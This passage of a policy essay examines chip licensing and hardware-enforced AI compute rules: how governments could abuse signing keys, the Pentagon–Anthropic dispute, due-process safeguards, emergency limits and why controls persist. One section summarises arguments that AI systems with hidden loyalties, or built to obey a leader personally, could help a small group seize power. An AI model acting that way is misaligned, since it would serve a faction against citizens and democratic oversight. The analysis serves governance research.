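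Licences also make partial refusal possible. In Petrie's design, the authority decides how many operations each licence allows. If it gave a company half the operations it needed, a 29-day training run would take 58 days. The company might blame a backlog at the licensing office, and would find it hard to prove that the authority had slowed it deliberately.

### Denying computing power to opponents

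A government could use licences to weaken an opposition party, a newspaper or a competitor of a company it favours. Few parties or newspapers own AI chips, so the government would usually have to threaten the cloud company that serves them into dropping them. An AI developer with its own chips would be more exposed, since it could lose its research and its customers at the same time.

Governments can already send police to a data centre or have its electricity cut off. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical obstacle to restrictions on data centres. Licences are dangerous because withholding one takes fewer people and attracts less attention. It might take only one official, while a raid requires officers who are willing to carry it out and usually a warrant.

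Refusing licences to a rival might not even require a decision in each case. In one of Petrie's examples, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need two licences per block per day, or two billion licences a day. Only a program could sign that many. Anyone able to edit the program's list of refused owners could deny a rival licences, even if the law gave that decision to someone else.

### Exempting the government's own systems

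A government could also exempt its own chips from the rules and leave its opponents' chips alone. If a government agency held the key in the licensing version of the example rule, it could license its own project without the audit. With 100,000 H100 chips running at the rate assumed earlier, the agency could train a model using 10^27 operations, ten times what the rule allowed anyone else, in about 290 days.

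Such an exemption could look routine. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An exemption would also be harder to discover than a refusal, because a company that loses its chips will complain, while only people inside the project need to know about an exemption.

### Replacing the people who hold the keys

An official who holds a signing key can refuse an improper order, but the government may be able to appoint someone who will obey it. The chip checks only the signature, so it would accept a rule signed by the replacement.

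In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and left. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening. The two refusals barely delayed the firing, but they caused a public outcry that badly damaged Nixon. Key holders who resigned publicly could raise a similar alarm. A government that planned ahead would avoid this by appointing loyal officials.

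### Why AI might make a seizure of power easier

People who try to seize a state have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Leaders could have AI systems built to obey them personally, or someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army and civil service later adopted. A small group could also have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or developing weapons.

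Chip licences matter most for the last of these dangers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent groups share access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself. Selective licensing could defeat this, because groups denied licences might still have copies of the models but no working chips to run them on.

Aarne and Petrie note that if a country's military consisted largely of AI systems, whoever controlled those systems would control the country. They suggest that hardware guarantees could help by enforcing the proper chain of command, including democratic civilian control. For that to work, the keys would have to belong to people a would-be dictator could not replace.

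One objection to the coup argument is that it assumes abilities AI does not yet have, such as patrolling a city or guarding a prison. Another is that winning control takes more than labour. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup tend to join the side they expect to win, so plotters succeed by convincing everyone that the outcome is settled. Better AI would not automatically convince them, though silencing opponents at the right moment might help. Plotters who replaced people with AI would also have fewer people left to check whether the AI was serving them.

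These objections make a sudden coup run by AI seem unlikely in the near future. They are less convincing against a slower danger, in which an elected government keeps its army and civil service and uses licences to make its opponents slightly weaker before each election.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US government used national security powers against Anthropic, the domestic AI company that makes the Claude models, and two courts reached different results. The Defense Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025, the department demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans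 and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The government responded on 27 February and 3 March 2026, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At a hearing in July, the judge called the ban on contractors a "secondary boycott". The government's lawyer said the ban was no longer part of the case and did not say categorically whether it would have been lawful as Hegseth announced it, Lawfare reported.

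The department said it was concerned that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security tasks that the department considered necessary and covered by the contract. A chip owner who depends on someone else's updates has much the same worry. A department that saw a supplier's restrictions as a security risk would probably also want its own chips exempted from any licence that another office could refuse.

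Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and the president's order to federal agencies, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On 27 August, she permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to the Daily Journal.

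The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the company had to challenge that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

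On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

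The department can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on department work, but other federal agencies may still buy it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

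A government is entitled to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic could keep running its chips and selling to other customers throughout the dispute. Refusing a company's operating licences would be far more damaging, because the company could then serve nobody. The dispute still shows how widely a broadly worded law can be applied. Anthropic argues that the appeals court turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor. A licensing law that allowed refusals for "security risk" would invite the same dispute, and judges might again hesitate to overrule the government if the refusal came during a war.

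### How public rules could restrain a company or faction

Without public control of computing power, a company could become a greater threat than the government. If its model were far ahead of all others, its managers might use it to gain political power, perhaps with allies in the army or the government. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute include extreme concentration of power among the risks that a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development would address. They concede that their measures would significantly expand government authority, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures and might be impossible.

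Who can lift a chip rule determines whether it restrains a faction inside the government as well as a company. If only several states together can change the training limit of 10^26 operations, a president, a general or the head of an AI company would need foreign approval to exceed it. If one government can license exceptions, the limit restrains the company but not the people who control the licensing office. International approval can therefore protect citizens from their own government as long as no national office can grant exceptions. This protection would cover only new training runs, so a faction could still run many copies of an existing model.

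### A licence refused before an election

Suppose a news organisation rents all 2,000 chips of a small cloud company to search through leaked government documents. Each chip's licence lasts seven days. Sixteen days before an election, the licensing office stops renewing the licences and says it suspects the company of buying smuggled chips. All 2,000 chips stop working at least nine days before the vote. The company sues immediately. Lin took 17 days to grant Anthropic temporary relief. If the company's case took as long, the chips would start working again the day after the election.

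Longer licences would keep more of the chips running until the vote. If licences lasted 90 days and the company spread its renewals evenly, renewing each licence just before it expired, only about 18 per cent of the chips would stop before the vote. If it always renewed with more than 16 days left, none would. But stolen chips could also keep running for up to 90 days. In Petrie's design, each block's allowance also returns to zero when the chip restarts, so a government that could briefly interrupt the electricity could stop all 2,000 chips at once, however long their licences were.

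Another safeguard is to give separate keys to the executive, the legislature and the courts. This could make matters worse, because anyone who must sign a licence can also block it by refusing to sign.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop the news organisation's chips | Who can exempt a government project from the 10^26 limit |
|---|---|---|
| The executive's | The executive | The executive |
| Any one of the three | Only all three together | Any one |
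| Any two of the three | Any two | Any two |
| All three | Any one | Only all three together |
| Any one for ordinary use, all three for an exemption | Only all three together | Only all three together |

The last arrangement is the safest against both abuses, but the chips would have to distinguish ordinary use from an exempted training run. Petrie's security blocks could not do this alone because each counts only the operations it authorises. They could enforce the ordinary licence, while a guarantee processor enforced the limit across the whole cluster. This arrangement would also make it harder to stop a dangerous user, as would accepting a licence from any one of several states.

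Separate keys help only if the people who hold them are independent. The government in a parliamentary system usually controls a majority in the legislature, and a long-serving president may have appointed many of the judges. Fixed terms would make key holders harder to replace, especially if removing one required a large majority in the legislature. Judges might be unwilling to sign licences for companies that could later appear before them, so courts might have to appoint a separate official to sign them.

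Aarne and Petrie propose that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states. If the news organisation's own government withheld licences, the cloud company could ask another state for them and have the chips running again the same day. But the government could still prosecute the company's managers, or accuse the news organisation of relying on a foreign power in the middle of an election campaign. The proposal would therefore work mainly by forcing the government to act openly, through police and courts. It would fail if governments agreed to refuse licences to one another's critics. Foreign licences should cover only ordinary use, since otherwise a friendly state could exempt the government's secret project.

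The office could refuse a licence simply by not signing it, so a public record of refusals would also have to record requests. Owners could enter each request in a public log, and the office would have 24 hours to sign a licence or publish a refusal. If it did neither, the log could count the request as refused. With billions of licences a day, the log would have to group them by owner and data centre. In the example, anyone could then see that one company's chips had lost their licences while its competitors' had not.

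The log would not restart the chips, but it would give the company evidence for its lawsuit, including any failure by the office to give reasons. Lin called the record the government used to justify its actions against Anthropic "slim". The log could leave out serial numbers and exact locations to make it less useful to foreign governments planning sanctions, and still show which owners the office had refused.

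Exemptions would need a record too, since people outside the government might otherwise never learn of them. A government would probably insist on keeping military projects secret. As a compromise, it could publish the number of exempted training runs and the total operations they used, and give the details to a legislative committee that included opposition members.

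## Notice, reasons and appeal when chip rules change

A record of refused licences helps a company only if someone has to consider its complaint. Due process requires the government to tell people what it intends to do to them and why, and to let them reply to an impartial official. A regulator who suspects that a company has broken a training limit normally opens a case, and the company can argue its side before it pays a fine. Under automatic enforcement, a guarantee processor halts the run as soon as its count reaches 10^26 operations, so the company has to argue its side while its chips sit idle.

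A rule change may do the most harm to a party the authority has never dealt with. The authority knows the cloud company that owns the chips, but a start-up that rents them may first learn of a new rule from an error message. American law offers such customers little help. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing when the government cut off payments to their home, even though they would have to move, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. A court might treat cloud customers the same way, so a law on chip rules would have to give them rights expressly.

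### How automation mixes rules with cases

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron studied computer systems that American agencies used to administer welfare and other programmes. Agencies traditionally make general rules in public, after inviting comments, and decide individual cases with notice and a hearing. Citron argued that automated systems make rules and decide cases at the same time, without following either procedure. Programmers who built Colorado's benefits system changed more than 900 rules while translating them into code. One of their errors imposed unlawful income limits on breast cancer patients.

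In one of Citron's examples, a woman loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but the computer system does not. An official may have entered the wrong facts about her stay, or programmers may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. A factual mistake calls for a hearing, while a new rule should have gone out for public comment. The woman cannot find out which happened, so she does not know what to complain about.

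The example rule could produce similar cases. Suppose a customer's run halts after 8 × 10^25 operations because its training data include text generated by another company's model. In Petrie and Aarne's logging scheme, the text comes with a record of the chips that helped to produce it. If generating the text took 2 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches the limit. A programmer may have decided whether those operations count as part of the "training run" without noticing that this was a policy question.

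Citron recommends testing systems that automate policy before launch and after every policy change, using hypothetical cases and correct outcomes written by independent policy experts. Approvers could publish a set of these cases for each chip rule, including one about text written by a model, so that customers who cannot read code could still object to an outcome. Citron also suggests that agencies avoid automating policies that have never gone through public rulemaking.

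Officials at hearings tend to trust computers more than the people who dispute the computers' results. A company that challenged its operation count could not open the secure enclosure to prove the count wrong. Citron would require officials to explain in detail how far they relied on the automated result. A stronger check for chips would be to recalculate the count from saved logs, using a program that a different team had written.

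### General rules and decisions about one party

Citron traces the line between rules and cases to two Supreme Court decisions about taxes in Denver. In 1908, the Court required a hearing for property owners whose tax depended on facts about their own land. In 1915, it did not require one for an increase that applied to everyone, because thousands of people could not all have a direct say.

Lowering the limit to 5 × 10^25 for all chips is a general change, so the approvers should publish the text and invite public comment. Refusing to renew one company's licence is a decision about that company, which should receive notice, reasons, a hearing and independent review. Petrie and colleagues similarly distinguish rulesets, which are generally the same for everyone, from "discretionary enforcement", which targets a device or user for conduct that the chip cannot observe. People therefore have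 to check the grounds for such enforcement.

A general rule can also be aimed at one company, for example when only one developer plans a run above the new limit. Approvers could detect this by testing the new rule in trial mode and counting the chip owners it would have stopped. If there were fewer than, say, five, each should get an individual hearing as well as the chance to comment. The trial would miss runs that companies had planned but not started, so approvers would also need to ask companies about their plans.

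### Weighing the interests when a cluster locks

American courts usually decide how much procedure the government owes someone by applying a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They consider three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

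George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and the Court held that he was not entitled to one. A beneficiary who won at a later hearing received all the missed payments, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*. A company whose cluster locked by mistake would be harder to compensate. At the rental price assumed earlier, 16,000 idle chips cost $768,000 a day. The government could reimburse that money, but it could not restore the customers or the lead over competitors that the company lost in the meantime.

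The risk of error depends on why the chips stopped. A properly tested counter should rarely be wrong about whether a run reached 10^26 operations. An official's suspicion that a company bought smuggled chips is much more likely to be mistaken, and the company may have invoices that would disprove it. A hearing is therefore more useful when smuggling is suspected, though the government's interest may be just as strong.

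Judge Richard Posner, whom Citron cites, reads the test as a search for the lowest total cost of wrong decisions and procedure. Let *p* be the chance that the company is innocent, *L* its loss for each day its chips are locked, and *H* the expected harm for each day that a guilty company keeps running. Ignoring the cost of the hearing itself, the authority should hear the company before locking its chips if

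*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

With *L* at $768,000 a day and *p* at 0.2, hearing the company first is better as long as *H* is below $192,000 a day. The harm from unpaid duties on imported chips might fall below that figure, but the harm from training a model that could help make a weapon would be far above it. Courts do not decide cases by formula, and nobody can estimate *H* precisely, but the formula is still useful for comparing a full lock with a partial one. If 70 per cent of the chips run finished models for customers and the danger lies in training, stopping only the training cuts the company's loss to about $230,000 a day and removes most of the harm.

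Citron objects that courts applying the test to one case at a time undervalue investigations of software. Suppose an expert would charge $400,000 to find out whether a counter had recorded some operations twice. A court would be very unlikely to order this for a customer with $50,000 at stake. But if the same bug had stopped 200 customers, the investigation would cost $2,000 per customer, and the repair would protect later customers at almost no extra cost. Reviewers of chip decisions should therefore be able to combine complaints about the same ruleset.

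### The Entity List and Nvidia's letters

The US government already has a power much like refusing a licence. Its Entity List names organisations and people, mostly foreign, that exporters may not supply with certain American goods without permission. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the list. According to the bureau's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), a listing requires reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to believe that the party threatens American national security or foreign policy interests.

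Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a party to the list by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously, so a single agency can keep a company on the list. An agency that loses a vote can take the matter to higher committees and eventually to the president, but the company cannot. The company may ask for removal in writing, a right that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) made explicit in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing. The committee normally votes within 30 days of receiving the request from its chair, and the company cannot challenge the decision through the bureau's ordinary appeals process.

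The bureau can list a company without prior notice or public comment. Removal can be quick if the company makes commitments in return. On 10 November 2025, the bureau removed Arrow China Electronics Trading and six other names that it had listed under a related Hong Kong company. It cited the businesses' promises to improve export compliance and new information about how they were connected. The bureau had added the Hong Kong entry a month earlier, on 9 October. The Hong Kong company itself stayed on the list.

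The committee can also have the department inform a company individually, in what exporters call an "is informed" letter, instead of publishing a rule. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, and the government cited the risk of military use. Five days later, Nvidia told investors that it might lose about $400 million in sales that quarter. The department published a general rule on 7 October.

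In October 2023, the department released stricter chip rules that were to take effect after 30 days, but six days later it told Nvidia by letter that they applied to its main data-centre chips immediately. In April 2025, another letter restricted the H20, and Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government relented that summer after Nvidia's chief executive lobbied the president, not because of a formal appeal.

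Nvidia's customers in China lost the chips they had ordered but received no letter. Competitors and the public cannot read such a letter unless the recipient discloses it. The equivalent for chip rules would be a signed file that reached only one company's data centres.

### Ralls, Kadi and the evidence behind a decision

In 2012, Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects near a navy training site in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected. That September, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls sued, and in July 2014 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that the government had violated its right to due process.

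According to Wiley's *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014) and the law firm Hunton, the government should first have told Ralls about its intended action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Another firm, Morgan Lewis, noted that until then the government had typically shared no information about its reasons, and that the ruling did not require it to disclose classified material. The court did not decide whether the wind farms were a security risk. Many chip owners would lack the due process rights that Ralls had, because American courts generally deny them to foreign organisations with no property or presence in the United States.

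European courts went further in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. A United Nations committee put him on a list of suspected terrorist financiers in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets two days later. In September 2008, the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of reasons that October, considered his reply and listed him again.

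Kadi challenged the new listing and won in 2010 and again on appeal in July 2013. The EU's highest court held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, and the EU had followed. The EU had argued that it was only carrying out a UN decision. Any system with several approvers risks a similar defence, since a national licensing office might claim that it was only applying an international ruleset.

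### The duty to give reasons online

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a user's post or suspends an account must generally send the user a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual basis, any use of automation and the ways to complain. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not rely on automated systems alone to decide a complaint. If a public authority ordered the removal, the platform still has to pass on the reasons.

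Users can also turn to certified outside bodies, which normally decide within 90 days but cannot bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reported in 2025 that most of its first decisions favoured the user, often by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed post. The Act covers online content, not locked chips, but it offers a way to reach cloud customers, since it makes the company that deals with the user responsible for explaining, even if the order came from someone else.

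| Case | When the party received reasons or evidence | What happened to the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's six listed names, 2025 | At the public listing | Ended after about a month |
| Nvidia's A100 and H100, 2022 | In the letter, as a general risk of military use | A public rule replaced it after six weeks |
| Ralls's wind farms, 2012 | After nearly two years and a court ruling | The parties settled in 2015 |
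| Kadi's assets, 2001 | After seven years and a court ruling | Ended after eleven years |
| A platform user in the EU | At the latest when the restriction takes effect | The user can complain for at least six months |

Ralls and Kadi won important rulings, but a chip is usually out of date within a few years. If a cloud company waited as long as Kadi did, its chips would be obsolete by the time it won. Chip users therefore need most of their protection on the day a restriction takes effect.

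### Turning the rights into chip functions

David Dalrymple's original concept for flexHEG comes close to giving owners a right to notice. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, said that owners should be able to trust the hardware not to impair availability, meaning their ability to run computations, "except according to transparently disclosed policies". The authority could block some computations, but it could have no secret means of shutting down an owner's service. Dalrymple allowed an exception for confidential data, such as the questions in a safety test.

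Taken literally, a requirement to disclose the policy would not prevent arbitrary decisions. Officials could meet it by publishing a policy that every chip stops without a fresh licence, and still refuse licences without giving their reasons. The policy would also have to state the permitted grounds for refusal.

Chips could partly enforce the requirements for notice and reasons by rejecting any update without a public explanation. The signed update file would contain fingerprints of the plain-language explanation, the source code and the test cases, and all three would appear in the public update log. The chip could confirm that an explanation existed but not that it was accurate, so reviewers would still have to compare it with the code.

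A chip could also delay restrictive changes. If the rule is a single number, fixed code can detect that a new limit of 5 × 10^25 is lower than the old limit of 10^26 and wait 30 days before applying it. If rules are written in a restricted language, a tool like Cedar's could compare the old and new versions. No general check of this kind is possible for arbitrary firmware, so the delay would have to apply to every firmware update unless the approvers declared an emergency.

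Every refusal should come with a reason code. For the text written by another model, the code might give the ruleset version, the rule, the total of 10^26 operations and the 2 × 10^25 that came with imported data. The customer could then see that the dispute was about the meaning of "training run", not a faulty counter. The cloud company should have to pass the code on to the customer, but neither would need to send it to the authority unless they appealed. If the guarantee processor signed the code, the customer could also check whether the chip, rather than the cloud company, had stopped the job. Otherwise, cloud companies could blame chip rules for their own decisions. Outsiders faced a similar problem when they could not establish who had disconnected the prosecutor Karim Khan's email.

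A reason code is less informative when a licence runs out, because the chip can report only that it received no valid licence after a certain date. It cannot determine whether an official refused to sign, the owner failed to load the file or a connection broke, so the licensing office would have to supply the reason.

During an appeal, chips could keep running at a reduced level. Petrie and Aarne describe a minimal mode that slows the chip but that nobody can revoke. At a quarter of normal speed, 16,000 chips would need almost two years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, at the rate assumed earlier. A million chips would need only about 12 days, so designers should limit the total speed of a cluster instead of slowing every chip by the same fraction. A permanent mode would also be hard to repair. Alternatively, the appeal body could sign a 30-day licence for running finished models. It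 could tighten the terms if they proved too loose, but it would need its own key and the independence to use it.

The chips should save an encrypted copy of the half-trained model before they halt, so that a wrongful lock doesn't destroy the customer's work. If the count was wrong, someone must sign a correction to the log as well as give permission to restart, or the run will stop again at its next operation. The correction should name the run and the disputed entry, so that nobody can use it to erase other operations.

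Unlocking chips should also need no more signatures than locking them did. The Entity List requires more votes to remove a company than to add one. If compulsory chip updates followed the same rule, a single approver could keep a company's chips locked after the others had recognised a mistake. The drawback of easier reversal is that a few lenient approvers could unlock the chips of a company that really was dangerous.

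### An ordinary change with 30 days' notice

Suppose the approvers want to lower the limit to 5 × 10^25, and updates last 90 days from installation.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The approvers publish the draft rule, its code, the evidence and the test cases. Cloud companies inform their customers. |
| 21 | The comment period ends. |
| 30 | The approvers answer the main objections, publish the final text and sign the update. The 30 days' notice begins. |
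| 30 to 60 | Owners install the update in stages. Chips record what the new limit would stop but do not enforce it. |
| 60 | The new limit takes effect on every chip that has the update. |
| 119 | The last old updates expire, if owners installed them on day 29. |

An owner who installed the old update on day 29 would have almost three months before the new limit applied, even without a notice period. A cloud company's customer cannot delay the limit this way, because the company decides when to install updates. The 30-day delay therefore protects customers more than owners, and works only if the chip enforces it.

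Thirty days may still be too short for runs already in progress. A company with 16,000 chips needs about 181 days to perform 10^26 operations. If it started a run 30 days before the draft appeared, it would have performed about 5 × 10^25 operations and spent about $69 million on computing by day 60, when the new limit would take effect and its chips would halt. The approvers could let runs that had started before day 0 finish under the old limit. To prevent owners from falsely claiming to have started such runs, the guarantee processors would have to sign a record of each model's weights and operation count on day 0.

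### An emergency change that expires by itself

Now suppose researchers discover that a new training method makes models above 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, and the approvers cannot wait 60 days.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The approvers sign and publish a temporary limit that expires after 14 days. |
| Hour 24 | They publish their reasons and give affected owners the evidence that is not secret. Cloud companies pass it on to customers whose runs have stopped. |
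| Day 5 | An independent panel hears the owners and customers. |
| Day 10 | The panel decides which runs can safely resume and publishes its reasons. |
| Day 14 | The temporary limit ends, unless the approvers have signed a single renewal of 14 days. |
| Day 44 | The approvers report how many runs they stopped and how many of those they stopped by mistake. |

Fourteen idle days would cost the company with 16,000 chips at most about $11 million in computing time. Any longer restriction would have to go through the ordinary procedure, which the approvers could start on the first day. Even with a renewal, the temporary limit would last only 28 days, so the approvers would have to shorten the comment and notice periods to avoid a gap before the longer restriction took effect.

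When the temporary limit expires, chips should return to the looser rule that applied before. If they locked, as they do when an ordinary update expires, the end of the emergency would shut them down. They should also reject a third emergency limit on the same subject within, say, six months. Otherwise, approvers could sign a new one every two weeks, and temporary powers often outlast their purpose, for reasons the next section examines.

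Speed is a harder problem because the owner controls what reaches the chip. Under the basic procedure, an unwilling owner could ignore the emergency limit until the current update expired, and by then the limit would have lapsed. Dalrymple suggested that policies might change as often as every 10 minutes, partly to respond to AI catastrophes. Chips could receive them by one-way broadcast, so no data would have to leave a secure site. Such changes would be compulsory only if chips stopped or slowed down whenever a fresh message failed to arrive. With a 10-minute lifetime, an hour-long failure at the broadcaster would therefore stop or slow every chip. Designers could limit the short lifetime to the largest training clusters and let hospitals and other users of finished models keep the longer one.

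### When notice would help the wrong people

Publishing the full details of a repair can teach attackers how to exploit the flaw. The approvers could instead publish what the repair does to users and withhold the technical details for about 90 days, by which time the flawed version would have expired on nearly all chips in use. If a counter had been missing one kind of operation, for example, the notice could warn that some totals would rise by up to 5 per cent. Reviewers from every approver would see the full code before signing. Approvers should not be able to delay publishing the text of a new limit or condition in this way, because owners need to know it.

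The evidence may also be secret. If an intelligence agency learned from an informant that a company was training a forbidden model, showing the company the report might endanger the informant. The court in Kadi's case offered a workable answer, which is to have judges examine the secret evidence themselves and decide whether the authority has good reason to withhold it. If the reason is good, the judges can consider whether to give the person a summary, or take into account that the person could not reply in full. If the reason is not good and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judges rule only on what the person has seen.

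Citron discusses a similar idea for the American "No Fly" list, in which an independent board with security clearance would count how often the system named the wrong people. An international panel for chips would find it harder to get evidence, since a state might refuse to show its intelligence to reviewers from a rival. A state that refused could still stop the chips through the emergency procedure, but the restriction should end after 14 days unless the state produced evidence that the panel could examine.

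Delay also gives people time to do what the new rule is meant to prevent. At the assumed rate, 100,000 chips could just complete one run of 10^26 operations within the notice period, and a million chips could complete about ten. For a general change, this is partly a drawback of predictable law, because those runs are still legal when they start. If the approvers believe even one more run could be catastrophic, they should use the emergency procedure and defend that judgement afterwards.

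Advance notice is riskier when the target is a single suspected violator, because the company could respond by copying a dangerous model to unregulated hardware. In 2008, the EU's highest court accepted that the authorities could freeze Kadi's assets without warning, since he might otherwise have moved them. A licensing authority could likewise stop a suspect's training runs and block transfers of model weights without notice, then give its reasons within a day and a hearing within a week. Meanwhile, the company could keep serving customers with models that the authority had no reason to suspect.

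## Why the power to change chip rules may be hard to remove

When a 14-day emergency limit expires, only that rule ends. The approvers can still sign another, and the chips will still apply it. Removing the approvers' power to change the rules is harder than letting one rule lapse, and it gets harder as more chips carry the mechanism.

### The rule, the authority and the hardware

Three things can persist after people stop wanting them: a particular rule, the authority to make rules, and the hardware that obeys them.

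| What persists | What would end it | What would still be there |
|---|---|---|
| The limit of 10^26 operations | A new ruleset without the limit | Approvers who can restore it, and chips that will obey |
| The approvers' authority | A final update that gives each owner control of its own chips | Hardware that could serve a new authority |
| The hardware | Replacing the chips | Factories and laws that could bring the mechanism back |

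Suppose the approvers decide that the limit was a mistake and sign a ruleset without it. Developers can then train models of any size. But the new ruleset also expires after 90 days, and the chips then lock unless the approvers sign another one, which could restore the limit.

In the basic flexHEG procedure, closing the signing offices would shut down the chips. Governments would therefore have a defensible reason to keep those offices open long after people stopped wanting the rules. Ordinary regulation also leaves an agency behind, but if a government closes that agency, the companies it supervised keep operating.

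### How quickly controlled chips become the majority

Let *S* be the computing power of the world's AI chips on the day when manufacturers start putting the mechanism into every new chip. If the total doubles every *T* months, it reaches *S* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* months. If nobody retires an old chip, the uncontrolled part is still *S*, so the controlled share is

1 − *S* / (*S* × 2^(*t*/*T*)) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*).

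The newest estimate of growth comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Its *Data Insights* for October 2026 estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total stock of computing power tripled in 2025, doubling about every 7.6 months. The stock grew faster than sales because sales had surged in 2023 from a low base. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, growth in the stock should gradually slow to match.

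| Doubling time of the stock | Controlled share after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months, as in 2025 | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| 9 months, the recent rate for sales | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 24 months, if growth slows sharply | 29% | 50% | 65% |

These are shares of computing power. The share of chips would rise more slowly, because each new chip does more work than an old one. Retiring old chips would raise both shares.

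The formula also counts time only from when every new chip has the mechanism, and designing and manufacturing such chips would take years. If only a fraction of new computing power had the mechanism, the share of all computing power with it would be proportionally smaller. For example, if a country required it only on exports, and exports made up a quarter of new computing power, the worldwide share after two years would be 21 per cent instead of 84. An importing country whose own stock doubled every nine months would still reach 84 per cent, so the mechanism would spread fastest among owners who had no say in its design.

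Growth at this pace may not last. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, although they are not statistically significant. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and is not guaranteed to keep rising.

If growth in the stock of chips slowed, the mechanism would be harder to remove than it was to introduce. Suppose controlled chips reach 84 per cent of the stock in two years of rapid growth, and governments then tell manufacturers to leave the mechanism out. If the stock then doubles every 24 months, uncontrolled chips made after that decision will take more than five years to reach the same share. Owners could move faster by scrapping working chips, but they would throw away most of two years' purchases.

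### Removal by signature or by replacement

An owner cannot take the guarantee processor out, because opening the secure enclosure would wipe the keys and might destroy the chip. The approvers could instead sign a final update that never expires and lets each owner choose its own rules. Under the basic procedure, every approver would have to sign it, so a single approver that benefited from the system could keep it in place on every chip in the world by refusing.

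Requiring fewer signatures for a final update would make the power easier to remove, but a few approvers could then release everyone from a limit that was still preventing a disaster. Removal would also be permanent on those chips, since owners could refuse any later update that restored control.

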